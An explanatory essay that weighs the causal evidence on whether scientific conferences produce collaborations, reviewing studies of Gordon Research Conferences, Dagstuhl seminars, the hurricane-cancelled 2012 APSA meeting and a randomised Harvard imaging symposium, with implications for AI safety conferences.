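# Do scientific conferences cause collaborations and career opportunities? The causal evidence and what it implies for AI safety conferences

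## What it means for a conference to cause a collaboration

At scientific conferences, researchers present recent or unfinished work, listen to other people's, and talk in the breaks. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) cites a count of about 25,000 professional research conferences a year in the United States alone. Funders and employers pay for them partly in the belief that meeting there leads people to write papers together, apply for grants together or hire one another. The same belief underlies AI safety conferences, which are general or technical meetings whose stated aims include connecting people who work or want to work on reducing risks from AI.

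A conference causes a collaboration only if the collaboration would not have happened in the counterfactual, where the conference did not take place or the same people did not attend. Two specialists in one small field who meet at a conference might well have found each other six months later anyway, through a former supervisor or an email. People who met at a conference and later worked together are easy to find, but it is much harder to work out how many of them would have done so without it.

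Attendance records can't show what would have happened without a conference, because people who attend already differ from people who don't. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) examines the Dagstuhl seminars, which are invitation-based computer science meetings at a conference centre in Germany. It gives every author in a large computer science database a centrality score, which rises with the number of the author's papers and the centrality of their coauthors. The median score of seminar invitees was about sixteen times that of other authors. This kind of difference, which exists before the event but can be mistaken for its effect, is called selection.

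Active researchers may also gain coauthors with or without conferences because productivity itself leads to collaboration. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) inferred from asymmetries in the statistical relation between researchers' publication counts and their numbers of coauthors that productivity more plausibly generates collaboration than the reverse. This evidence deserves less weight than an experiment would. But if the inference is right, when a productive researcher gains coauthors after a conference, that is roughly what we would expect without the conference.

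### Pairs, baselines and displacement

A collaboration takes at least two people, so many studies count pairs (also called dyads) instead of individuals. A meeting of n participants contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, counted 4,007 participants in the programme of the American Political Science Association's 2009 meeting, which makes 8,026,021 pairs. Almost no such pairs ever write anything together. The baseline rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs without the treatment, is therefore tiny, and a percentage increase is hard to interpret unless the baseline is reported with it.

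A hypothetical meeting of 100 people has 4,950 pairs of attendees. If 2 in every 1,000 pairs would have collaborated anyway, that makes about ten collaborations. If the meeting raises the rate to 3 in 1,000, there are about fifteen. This increase can be correctly described as 50 percent, 0.1 percentage points, or about five more collaborations, but the three descriptions give very different impressions of the meeting's effect.

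Five new collaborations need not mean five additional pieces of research, either. Researchers have limited time, so a new partner may displace someone they would otherwise have worked with. Conferences are usually thought to help by reducing the time and effort needed to find a suitable partner and judge whether working together would be worthwhile. This can give a researcher a better partner without giving her an extra one, and a count of collaborations would not measure that improvement. Frota and colleagues similarly caution, based on their own result, that encouraging collaboration may not by itself raise scientific output.

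Papers are also slow to appear, so some researchers count co-applications, where two people are named on the same grant application, as an early sign of collaboration. Co-applications appear within months, but many never lead to joint work.

### Attending, sharing a room and talking

"The effect of a conference" can mean three different things. The first is the effect of attending rather than staying at home, which includes the talks, dinners and chance encounters. The second is the effect of being near a particular person at the event, given that both attended. The third is the effect of talking to that person. A funder deciding whether to pay for a meeting needs to know the effect of attending, while an organiser drawing up a seating plan needs to know the effect of being near someone.

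People who share a room at a conference often don't talk to each other. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) studied a Harvard symposium that assigned medical researchers to rooms at random. The researchers wore badges that sensed when two wearers faced each other at close range. Of the pairs analysed, 26.6 percent had been in the same room, but only 7.8 percent had talked for a minute or more. The reported correlation between the two implies that about one in six pairs who shared a room talked, compared with about one in twenty pairs who didn't share one.

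Other meetings look far more sociable, partly because the researchers defined contact more loosely. *Building connections* (Génois, Zens and colleagues, 2019) used proximity sensors at two conferences in Cologne to record, every twenty seconds, which participants were face to face within about a metre and a half. By that standard, 79 percent of possible pairs made contact at one conference and 51 percent at the other, and around half of the connections changed from one day to the next. Professors connected with fewer people than other participants did, although they stayed just as long. At a business mixer studied by Paul Ingram and Michael Morris, many of the executives made fewer new contacts than they had intended and valued the time with people they already knew, according to Columbia Business School's summary of the study.

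Sharing a room can have a small effect even if conversation has a large one. In the Harvard figures, sharing a room raised a pair's chance of talking by roughly 12 percentage points, so only about one pair in eight talked because of the room. If rooms matter only because they lead to conversation, the effect of a conversation is about eight times the effect of a shared room.

### Subtracting the trend

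The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare attendees before and after the meeting, but this fails when collaboration is rising for everyone. Comparing attendees with non-attendees afterwards fails too, because of selection. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Here is an example with four invented numbers for average joint papers per person.

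| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Non-attendees | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The attendees gained three papers and the non-attendees gained two without any conference, so the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 paper. The attendees finished two papers ahead, but they had started one ahead.

That answer is right only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the meeting. This assumption can fail. Staudt and colleagues found that Dagstuhl invitees' output and numbers of coauthors rose in the years before a seminar and tended to fall a few years after it, probably because organisers invite people at a peak of activity. Compared with researchers whose output was steady, the invitees would seem to have been harmed by their invitations, or to have benefited if the comparison ended while their output was still rising.

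### Gordon Research Conferences

Chai and Freeman made the most careful comparison of this kind. They studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of small specialist meetings in the natural sciences. At each meeting, between 80 and 150 people spend a week together at a remote site, with a single track of talks and informal activities in the afternoons. Applicants submit an abstract, and a committee of researchers decides who gets in. If any short meetings produce collaborations, these probably do.

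The two economists digitised the attendance lists of 15 biology conferences held between 1992 and 1995 and linked 1,254 attendees to their publications. From a database of about nine million researchers, they matched each attendee with one or two non-attendees who worked on the same topics and were most similar in years since first publication and in recent papers, collaborations and citations. This gave them 2,016 comparison researchers. In the five years before the conferences, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, and their yearly trends were similar.

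Matching cannot account for motive. A scientist who is looking for new partners is more likely both to apply to a conference and to find partners by some other route. Chai and Freeman tried to remove this problem with instrumental variables. An instrument affects whether people attend, but affects their later collaborations only through attendance. The analyst then uses only the part of attendance that the instrument predicts. Chai and Freeman's instruments were distance from the venue, years of experience, and how closely a researcher's profile resembled that of the average attendee.

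Across the whole sample, attendance had no statistically significant effect on collaboration. Relative to non-attendees, attendees' collaborations with anyone rose by 2.1 percent, and their collaborations with other participants fell by 1.8 percent. The positive findings come from splitting the sample by whether researchers had already written with another participant. Attendance raised collaborations with other participants by 19.5 percent among those who had and by 9.4 percent among those who had not.

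Splitting the sample makes sense, since old collaborators often travel to the same meetings. But it is odd that the effect is positive in both groups and about zero overall, since the two groups make up the whole sample. Part of the reason may be that the estimation differs between them. Researchers with no earlier ties have a "before" value of zero by definition, so for them the analysis only compares attendees with non-attendees afterwards. The 19.5 percent estimate also only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

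The 9.4 percent increase applies to the number of papers plus one. Many researchers have no joint papers with participants in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so Chai and Freeman added one to every count before taking logs. For someone who would otherwise have written nothing with the other participants, the increase is slightly less than a tenth of a paper a year. Without the instruments, attendance appeared to increase such collaborations by a factor of more than ten. Chai and Freeman take the drop as a sign that the instruments corrected for some of the selection, but some of it is surely due to the change of scale, because the larger estimate applies to papers rather than papers plus one.

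The instruments are the weak part of the design. Years of experience affect how people collaborate whether or not they attend a conference. Chai and Freeman concede that geography may influence collaboration through other channels, and that organisers do not choose venues at random. They conclude that part of the pattern reflects people using the conference to pursue collaborations they were seeking, and not a purely causal impact. They omit this qualification from their 2020 summary for the Strategic Management Society, which describes a significant impact on participants' research path and career, although they had measured publications and not jobs.

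Other things equal, junior attendees, with ten years or less since their first paper, formed 64.4 percent more collaborations with fellow participants than senior attendees did. Researchers who already had more ties to participants also formed more, and those based farther from the venue formed fewer. But these figures compare attendees only with one another. A young scientist whose network was about to grow anyway would be counted as having benefited from the conference, so the result for juniors is little more than a good hypothesis.

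### Invited but absent

Chai and Freeman first planned to compare accepted applicants who attended with accepted applicants who did not, but the organiser's privacy concerns prevented it. Staudt and colleagues made a similar comparison for Dagstuhl seminars, between invited people who attended and invited people who did not. They left out the absentee group of any seminar with too few absentees. Because the organisers chose both groups, their preference for prominent people cannot explain a difference between them.

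The researchers tracked two measures of joint work year by year: the share of all possible pairs in a group who had written together, and the share of the group's coauthored papers that had at least two authors from inside the group. Attendees scored higher than absentees on both measures, but they had also done so before the seminar. There was no lasting rise afterwards, and both groups' scores drifted downward. Staudt and colleagues then separately examined two cases where an effect should be easiest to see: ten seminars whose invitees did not already share a conference and had collaborated comparatively little, and researchers with at most five years of publications. Neither case showed a visible change.

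The Dagstuhl team looked for visible trends in plots of medians and ranges and did not estimate an effect with a margin of error. A group of 40 has 780 pairs. If every member gained a tenth of a joint paper a year, close to what Chai and Freeman found for people without earlier ties, the group would produce about two more two-author papers annually, and the share of collaborating pairs would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in such plots. The Dagstuhl result is therefore evidence against large effects but is compatible with the modest one at the Gordon conferences.

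The comparison is also still affected by selection, because invitees chose whether to come. Those who accepted were already more closely connected, and Staudt and colleagues suggest that the coauthorship network could partly predict who would accept. Other comparison groups have different problems. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024) studies a long-running programme of the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and matches members with controls chosen from the members' own coauthors. These controls are of similar calibre and work in the same field, but they may benefit indirectly from the programme, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

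All of these designs rely on assumptions about why some people attended and others did not. A natural experiment avoids most of those assumptions because an outside event determines who is exposed to a meeting, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, when a hurricane led to the cancellation of the 2012 American Political Science Association meeting, the people on the programme had already applied and been accepted, just like those in years when the meeting went ahead. Random assignment goes further, because a lottery puts researchers in the same room regardless of their ambitions or old friendships. However, it measures the effect of being near another researcher, whereas the cancelled meeting helps measure the effect of attending.

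Neither design shows how far a result found in one setting holds in another (external validity). Chai and Freeman warn that their findings may apply only to small meetings on a specialised theme, and using a storm or a lottery to estimate an effect does not extend the estimate to other kinds of meetings.

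## Missing and displaced collaborations after the cancelled 2012 political science meeting

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans on Tuesday 28 August, two days before it was due to open, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The day before the cancellation, APSA still expected the meeting to go ahead, Inside Higher Ed reported. Nearly 5,500 people had registered and the organisers had scheduled more than 800 panels, according to the association's executive director, Brintnall (2012), in *Annual Meeting and Exhibit Review*.

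Campos and colleagues used the meeting's programme, published well before the storm formed, as a list of people who had planned to meet but didn't. If meetings lead to collaborations, these people should later have written papers together less often than people on the programmes of meetings that took place.

### Eight programmes and 86 million pairs

For comparison, Campos and colleagues used the APSA programmes from 2009 to 2011 and the Midwest Political Science Association programmes from 2009 to 2012. The two associations hold the largest meetings in the field. Both meetings last four days and consist mostly of panels with four papers, a chair and a discussant who comments on the papers. The Midwest meeting takes place in April, so the 2012 meeting had ended months before the storm. Unlike the Midwest meeting, APSA's also serves as a job market, which the cancellation stopped too.

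The eight programmes name 17,467 academics. Each academic counts once for every programme they appear on, which gives 36,956 entries and about 86 million pairs. Campos and colleagues left out pairs who were presenting a paper together at the meeting, because publishing that paper later would not be a new collaboration.

They then searched for joint work among 113,895 working papers in an online repository and 199,692 articles in political science journals and leading journals of neighbouring fields. A paper that appears soon after a meeting was probably almost finished beforehand, so they counted only working papers that appeared between one and three years after the meeting and articles published in the third and fourth calendar years after it. For the cancelled meeting, they counted working papers from September 2013 to August 2015 and articles from 2015 and 2016.

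The analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison with a separate baseline for each person. With i for the person, s for the meeting series and t for the year, the equation is

Yᵢₛₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δ·APSAₛ + β·(APSAₛ × 2012ₜ) + κ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₛₜ

Y is 1 if the person later wrote something with another participant in the same meeting, and 0 otherwise. The term α is the person's own tendency to do so, γ is what all meetings in a given year share, and δ is the constant difference between the two series. X covers things that change over a career, such as earlier publications and coauthors. β is the amount by which the people on the cancelled programme departed from what the other terms predict. Because each person has their own α, the estimate of β relies on people who appear on more than one programme.

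### The size of the loss

On average, 15.6 percent of the people listed in the programme later wrote something with another participant. The cancellation lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points, which Campos and colleagues report as a drop of about 16 percent. Holding a meeting therefore raises the chance from 13.2 to 15.6 percent, an increase of 18 percent. The 2012 programme listed 4,203 people, so about 100 more of them would have written with another participant if the meeting had been held.

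The standard error is 0.88 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 4.1 points. Even if every assumption of the method holds, the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from 4 percent to more than a quarter of these collaborators. Simple averages that don't account for each person's baseline show a fall of 1.6 points.

Campos and colleagues found that about six in every 100,000 pairs of people at the 2009 APSA meeting later collaborated. A simple difference-in-differences calculation suggests that the 2012 cancellation prevented 76 collaborations. They counted 548 and would have expected 624 had the meeting taken place.

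Press reports described these 76 pairs as 76 papers. Times Higher Education's *Conference cancellations could have 'big impact' on research* (2020) repeats the claim that 76 papers "never saw the light of day". But three participants who write one paper together make three pairs, and one pair may write several papers, so the number of papers could be higher or lower than 76.

The figure of 76 is also uncertain. When Campos and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of each pair, the estimate fell to the equivalent of about 65 pairs, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 130. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the standard error for the full set of pairs is calculated as if the pairs were independent. They are not, since a sociable political scientist belongs to thousands of them. The result for individuals is therefore a better basis for judging whether the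 cancellation had any effect.

### Who lost collaborators

The programmes don't show which coauthor would present a paper, so they include people who never planned to travel. Campos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for "sure participants", the 69 percent who appear as a sole author, a chair or a discussant. The table gives both sets of results in percentage points, before adjustment for earlier publications and coauthors. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

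| Later wrote with another participant who was | Average, everyone listed | Change, everyone listed | Change, sure participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone at the meeting | 15.6% | −2.4* | −2.4* |
| from the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| from a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2* | −2.7* |
| in the same session | 1.8% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| in the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5* | −1.2 |
| in a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 | −1.9 |
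| an existing coauthor | 3.4% | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| a new coauthor | 14.1% | −1.9* | −1.6 |

The clearest loss was in collaborations between institutions, which fell by about 18 percent for everyone listed and 25 percent for sure participants. The effect on collaborations within an institution disappears among sure participants, which makes sense because colleagues in the same department can meet without a conference. Consistent with this, Campos and colleagues found in the online appendix that the pairs that still formed in 2012 were 12 percentage points more likely to consist of two people from institutions with many participants.

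The results on research topic are less stable. APSA groups its sessions into 52 main themes, such as political psychology or conflict processes. Among everyone listed, the cancellation halved the chance of writing with someone from the same theme, but among sure participants the drop was half as large and not statistically significant. The drop was significant when Campos and colleagues instead weighted each person by their likelihood of having attended. A meeting probably helps people with related interests find each other, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as the published article's "doubling the likelihood".

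Campos and colleagues found no detectable effect of the cancellation on collaborations within the same session or between presenters and their discussants. Such collaborations are so rare that the estimate is compatible with a fall of one point from an average of 1.8, which would be more than half of them, so we can't conclude that panels are unimportant and that people find partners in the corridors instead.

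The claim that meetings mainly produce new partnerships also calls for some caution. The fall of 1.9 percentage points for new coauthors is larger than the 0.5 points for existing ones, but people are four times as likely to write with a new coauthor as with an existing one. The proportional falls are similar, at about 13 percent for new coauthors and 15 percent for existing ones. The result for new coauthors is also no longer statistically significant among sure participants. And some "new" coauthors were already working together at the time of the meeting but hadn't yet published. Of roughly 3,200 pairs of new coauthors who published an article in the window, nearly 600 had already published another one between the meeting and the start of the window.

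### Lost papers or different partners

These figures cover only collaborations between participants, so they don't show how much of the missing work was done with other partners instead. Campos and colleagues looked into this by counting all the articles each person published in the same period, whoever the coauthors were.

The cancellation caused no detectable fall in the total number of articles. The estimated loss is 0.01 articles per person, with a standard error twice as large. Articles with other participants fell by 0.024 per person, while articles with coauthors from outside the meeting rose by 0.018. If these estimates are right, outside collaborations replaced about three quarters of the lost articles, but neither change is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence of substitution.

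About 29 percent of the entries belong to people who attended both the APSA and the Midwest meeting in the same year. Their publication totals are identical for both meetings, which blurs any difference between the two. Without these people, articles with other participants fell by 0.039 per person and articles with outsiders rose by 0.024, offsetting about 60 percent of the fall. Again, neither change is significant. But the number of new coauthors from within the meeting fell significantly, by 0.056 per person (p = 0.005), while the total number of new coauthors did not fall. This is the study's best evidence of displacement, because it suggests that people found new coauthors elsewhere.

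We would also expect this pattern if Frota and colleagues are right that productive scientists attract collaborators because their work makes them visible. The cancellation would then change who a researcher's coauthors are more than how many she has.

However, the test is too weak to show whether people replaced the missing collaborations. If each of the 76 missing pairs would have written one two-author article and nothing replaced it, the 4,203 people would have lost 152 entries from their publication lists, or 0.036 per person. The confidence interval for total articles runs from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.03, so it is consistent with people having replaced all of the missing articles or none of them.

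The study does not support the headline of the University of Kent's press release, *Conference cancelled due to hurricane caused drop in academic output*. Campos and colleagues showed a drop in joint work among participants but not in output, and they say the signs of their estimates suggest that participants worked with other coauthors instead.

### Better journals

Displacement would still matter if the replacement partners were worse. Campos and colleagues' main argument for the value of meetings is that even if researchers write as many papers without them, the papers may not be as good.

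To test this, they looked at the 3,828 pairs of participants who published an article together in the window. Pairs from the cancelled meeting published in journals that ranked, on average, five places lower in a list of 149 (the confidence interval runs from about half a place to nine and a half). They were also 9 percentage points less likely to publish in a journal in the top quarter by impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, and 7 points more likely to publish in one in the third quarter.

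This comparison includes only pairs who published, and the cancellation affected which pairs did. If the missing collaborations were mostly good ones, the average quality of the remaining papers would fall even if missing the conference made none of them worse. The results for all possible pairs suggest that this explains a large part of the drop. They imply that about 58 fewer pairs published in top-quarter journals, with almost no net change in the other three quarters. An average meeting in the data produced roughly 480 publishing pairs, so losing 58 strong ones would by itself lower the average noticeably.

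This reading still supports the value of meetings, because it implies that the collaborations they produce are unusually good. But it does not show whether those collaborations displace equally good ones. A political scientist who would have written a strong paper with someone from the meeting may have written an equally strong one with an outsider, and the comparison leaves that paper out. Testing for this would require counting each person's articles in top journals regardless of coauthor. Campos and colleagues counted all articles this way but did not report the count by journal quality.

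The difference in journal quality was significant for new coauthors and for coauthors from different institutions, and close to zero for existing coauthors and those from the same institution. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that these groups differ. The contrast between new and existing coauthors also depends on who counts as an existing coauthor. When Campos and colleagues counted pairs who had published together shortly after the meeting as existing coauthors, the fall in journal rank became larger for existing coauthors (eight places) than for new ones (three and a half).

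### Better matches or better conversations

A meeting could improve joint papers by helping people find more suitable coauthors, or by giving existing coauthors time together to improve work they have already begun. The difference matters to organisers, who would introduce strangers to each other in the first case and provide quiet rooms to work in in the second. Campos and colleagues favour the first explanation, based on two tests.

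One test measures clustering, the tendency of a person's coauthors to be coauthors of each other. A researcher's four coauthors form six pairs, and if two of those pairs have published together, her clustering coefficient is 2/6, or about 0.33. A high value means she works inside a clique. If meetings introduce people from different circles, clustering should fall more after a meeting that takes place than after a cancelled one.

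Campos and colleagues measured the coefficient for each meeting's participants before and after the two-year publication window. It fell for every group, and among the APSA groups it fell least for the one whose meeting was cancelled. The Midwest figures in the same table make this much less striking than Campos and colleagues say.

| Meeting year | Change for APSA | Change for Midwest | Difference |
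|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −0.0469 | −0.0252 | −0.0217 |
| 2010 | −0.0402 | −0.0218 | −0.0184 |
| 2011 | −0.0387 | −0.0425 | +0.0038 |
| 2012 | −0.0299 | −0.0314 | +0.0015 |

The difference between the two series changed by 0.022 from 2010 to 2011, when both meetings took place, and hardly at all from 2011 to 2012. Dating the storm to 2011 would therefore give a larger estimated "effect" than using its true date. Most of the shift came from the Midwest series, whose meeting was not cancelled in any of these years.

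A regression with a separate baseline for each person gives somewhat better support for the idea that meetings break up cliques. Clustering was higher after the cancellation by 0.006 for everyone listed (p = 0.107) and by 0.021 for people who attended only one of the two meetings in a year (p = 0.04). Campos and colleagues expected an increase, but the support is weak because the yearly figures vary so much even without a storm.

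In the other test, they looked for a benefit from meeting face to face. They compared coauthored papers on the programme that had at least two authors who were sure to participate, and so could have talked at the meeting, with those that had only one. If conversation improves papers, the cancellation should have hurt the first group more. They found no difference in the chance of publication. But only about 4 percent of these papers appeared in a journal under matching authors and a similar title, and the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so they could have missed even a very large benefit from conversation.

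So the main evidence for better matches is that the losses fell on collaborations between institutions. This is reasonable evidence, because people in different cities depend more on meetings to find each other. But they also depend more on meetings to work together in person, so the same pattern fits the other explanation nearly as well.

In 2020, Times Higher Education quoted McQuillin as expecting that scholars without conferences would stick with their usual collaborators. The 2012 figures support at most a weaker version of this. People on the cancelled programme found as many new coauthors as we would expect if the meeting had gone ahead, but it is unclear whether more of these coauthors came from their own institutions or existing networks.

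### Boycotters, absentees and shared names

The natural experiment assumes that the 2012 participants were otherwise similar to those in other years, but a boycott may have changed who registered. Louisiana's constitution barred recognition of same-sex partnerships, and 1,109 academics signed a petition for a boycott. About half of them appear somewhere in the data, but only 30 had registered for the New Orleans meeting. If the missing petitioners were especially collaborative, the remaining participants would have written fewer papers together even if the meeting had not been cancelled.

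Campos and colleagues found no sign that the petitioners moved to the Midwest meeting instead, or that they differed from other participants in observable ways. The cancelled programme was also about as large as usual, with 4,203 people listed compared with an average of 4,204 in the previous three. The 2012 group was typical on most measures of past publications and coauthors.

The one exception is in the online appendix. The share of people without any previous publication was 3 percentage points higher on the 2012 programme than expected from the comparison, a highly significant difference. Unpublished researchers are probably less likely to coauthor later, so having more of them would make the cancellation look more harmful than it was. The personal baselines and the adjustment for earlier publications should remove most of this problem. It can't account for the whole result, because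 even if unpublished people never collaborated, 3 points more of them would lower the average by only about 1.2 points.

Most of the other imperfections probably make the measured effect too small. People who never planned to attend lost nothing when APSA cancelled the meeting, so including them dilutes the estimate. For sure participants, the fall is still 2.4 points, from a slightly lower average. People who attended both meetings in a year also dilute the estimate. If the storm kept two of them from starting a project, the missing paper lowers the count for the Midwest meeting as well as for APSA. Without them, the fall is 2.8 points from an average of only 10.3 percent, a relative fall of about 27 percent.

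There is a similar overlap between years, because two people may appear on both the 2011 and 2012 programmes. If the storm stopped them from starting a project in New Orleans that they would have published in 2015, that paper is missing from the results of both meetings, because the publication windows overlap. This would make the 2011 meeting a slightly flawed comparison.

Some people on the programme also met despite the cancellation. Several hundred participants were already in New Orleans when APSA cancelled, according to Law & Liberty's *Political Scientists Bow to the Laws of Nature*. Others presented their papers in department seminars, regional networks and other conferences, and Brintnall describes a clearinghouse that the association set up for these alternatives. The University of Michigan's *MPSA EITM Alumni Conference* records that one side event moved to the following April,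 alongside the Midwest meeting. The study therefore compares a meeting with whatever people arranged in its place. This is arguably the right comparison for a funder, since researchers would also make other arrangements if a meeting lost its funding.

Delay has the opposite effect. APSA met again in 2013, and some pairs who would have met in New Orleans presumably met then. If their first joint article came out in 2017, it falls outside the window and their collaboration counts as lost, although it was only late. Campos and colleagues have no later data to separate lost collaborations from late ones.

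The researchers linked programmes to publications by first and last name, which is another source of error. They found 493 names that could belong to more than one person, and checked by hand every joint publication involving one of them. They also repeated the analysis without people who had common surnames such as Smith or Wang, defined as those shared by more than 30 authors in the working-paper repository. The fall for individuals was then 2.2 points and still significant, but the estimate for all possible pairs, already borderline, was no longer significant.

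### One storm and one meeting

The most serious weakness, which checking names cannot fix, is that the data contain tens of thousands of entries but only one cancelled meeting.

Luck may affect all of a meeting's participants together. For example, one year's programme may happen to bring together people who suit each other, or a fashionable topic may produce a burst of joint papers. The comparison would then measure the effect of the cancellation plus any difference in luck between the 2012 APSA group and the others. Adding participants would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not separate its two parts. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a 2022 review of the method, explains that such shared shocks "do not wash out when averaging over many units within the same cluster", where a cluster is a group exposed to the same shock.

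Campos and colleagues clustered their standard errors by individual. This accounts for the fact that people who appear on several programmes tend to behave similarly each time, but not for a shock to the whole 2012 group. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) explains that standard errors that ignore such shocks are valid for the effect plus the difference in shocks between the groups, and for the effect alone only if that difference is zero.

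As a rough calculation, suppose each of the eight meetings has an independent shock with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is modest next to an average of 15.6 percent. The estimate compares the 2012 APSA meeting with the average of three earlier ones, and does the same for the Midwest meetings, so the shocks add 1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 = 2.67 to its variance. The standard error rises from 0.88 to about 1.9 points, and a fall of 2.4 points is no longer distinguishable from zero. With shocks half as large, the result would be borderline significant. Nobody has reported how large the shocks are.

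Clustering by meeting would not solve the problem either. The usual formula estimates the cancelled group's variability from how far the group differs from its fitted value. With only one cancelled meeting, the model fits that group perfectly, so the formula gives a variability of zero. *Assessing Inference Methods* (2019) shows that this severely understates the true uncertainty. Econometricians have developed tests for a single affected group, but these need extra assumptions or many comparison groups. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) cites one method that, under a typical assumption, needs at least 14 unaffected groups for a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level, and Campos and colleagues have only seven.

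The effect may still be real. Almost anyone would have predicted a fall in collaboration, and the fall is largest where people have the fewest other ways to meet. De Leon and McQuillin, in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, also found fewer citations after the cancellation, but that result comes from the same storm, so any chance differences in the 2012 group would affect it too. It is reasonable to believe that a large annual meeting causes some collaborations between institutions, but the 16 percent estimate is more uncertain than the published standard errors suggest.

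Programmes from before 2009 could narrow that range. Both associations had long met every year by then, and the same count for those years would show how much the difference between the two series changes when no meeting is cancelled. If it rarely changed by as much as two points, the 2012 result would be considerably more convincing.

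## Search costs and the Harvard symposium that assigned rooms at random

The collaborations lost when the political science meeting was cancelled were mainly between people at different institutions. It is less obvious that an organised event would help people who already work for the same university in the same city. In 2012, a team of social scientists and doctors tested whether it would at Harvard Medical School, using a lottery to decide who would spend 90 minutes in a room together.

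### Why neighbours fail to find each other

Economists call the effort of finding and assessing a partner a search cost. *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012), the first working paper on the Harvard experiment, divides this search into two stages. A researcher first has to find someone with knowledge or equipment she lacks, and then both have to decide that the project is worth their time. The second stage depends on things people rarely write down, such as what they want to work on next, how busy they are this year and whether they are easy to get along with.

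A cardiologist might suspect that a new kind of scan could detect a heart condition earlier. Forty imaging specialists may work within three miles of her. She can look up what they published two years ago, but not which of them want a new project. Finding out would take forty conversations, most of them useless, so she asks someone she has worked with before and never learns whether there was a better partner two buildings away.

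Search costs could explain why scientists mostly write papers with past coauthors and with people from their own institution or field. But scientists may also simply prefer familiar partners, or find projects easier to run with them. Records of who works with whom can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can, at least partly. Lowering search costs for randomly chosen pairs should create new collaborations only if those costs were preventing some.

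Online directories were supposed to lower these search costs. *Facebook for Scientists* (2008) describes several, including one with more than 480,000 profiles, and reports that a thorough literature search found no evaluation of how well they help start collaborations. From 2008, Harvard Medical School had a directory that anyone could search by name or keyword. The experiment therefore took place where contact details and publication lists were already easy to find.

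### The lottery

In November 2011, Harvard Catalyst, a centre that funds early-stage medical research at the university and its hospitals, invited Harvard's life scientists to apply for grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. It offered up to $800,000, mostly as fifteen grants of $50,000. The topic suited an experiment on finding partners because few people understand both scanners and diseases.

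Applicants first sent a short statement describing a medical problem that imaging might help solve. The organisers received 471 statements, rejected 36 as off topic and invited everyone else to a symposium. Forty-one of those invited did not come. The rest, together with a few invited imaging experts, made 402 participants, counting five experts once for each evening they attended. Nearly three quarters were faculty members, and 42 percent described themselves as imaging specialists rather than clinicians.

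The symposium took place on three evenings, from 31 January to 2 February 2012, with the same programme each time. After a half-hour introduction, participants went to one of four rooms, each holding between 28 and 43 people. Posters in a standard format, one for each participant, stood around the walls. They explained what the researcher was asking, why it mattered and what the project needed to succeed, in at most 300 characters each. For 45 minutes, half the participants in each room stood beside their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. During a 15-minute break between the two sessions, people from all four rooms could mix over refreshments.

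The published account, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017), explains that a random number determined each person's room. The team also randomised the position of each poster and who stood beside it first. They assigned evenings at random too, except that people could rule out dates in advance, so the main analysis compares only pairs who came on the same evening.

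Shortly afterwards, every participant received the same booklet with the names, contact details and posters of everyone from all three evenings. Pairs who had been in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as pairs who had shared one. If the pairs who had shared a room then applied for grants together more often, something that happened in the rooms must have caused the difference.

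Applications were due on 8 March, five weeks after the last evening of the symposium. Each needed at least two investigators, at least one of whom had to have attended, but the others could be anyone eligible. To avoid pushing people towards their roommates, the organisers told them that reviewers would not see who was on a team.

### Eight extra pairs

There were 26,664 pairs of participants who attended on the same evening. Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 later appeared on the same grant application, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues report this as a 75 percent increase, from 0.16 to 0.28 percent of pairs. The increase is about 72 percent when calculated from the counts instead of the rounded percentages.

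If pairs who shared a room had applied together at the same rate as other pairs, about 11 of them would have done so instead of 19. The result therefore depends on roughly eight extra pairs, or two for every three rooms. If four of the 19 pairs had not applied together, the estimated increase would have been 35 percent. However, the 19 pairs came from 18 separate applications, so one large team did not produce the result.

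Chance could fairly easily have produced this result. Of all pairs, a quarter shared a room, so if rooms made no difference, we would expect about 13 of the 52 pairs that applied together to have shared one. A simple calculation that treats the pairs as independent shows that luck would give 19 or more about one time in twenty. Boudreau and colleagues used standard errors that allow for the same person belonging to many pairs, and their basic estimate was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level.

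The published article gives a confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent for the increase, which does not fit its other figures. The estimated increase of 75 percent is not significant at the 5 percent level, so its 95 percent interval must include zero, and 75 should be near the middle. If the lower bound were minus 4, the interval would include zero, but its middle would still be too far from 75. The published estimate of 0.12 percentage points and its standard error of 0.07 imply an interval from a decrease of about 10 percent to an increase of about 160 percent.

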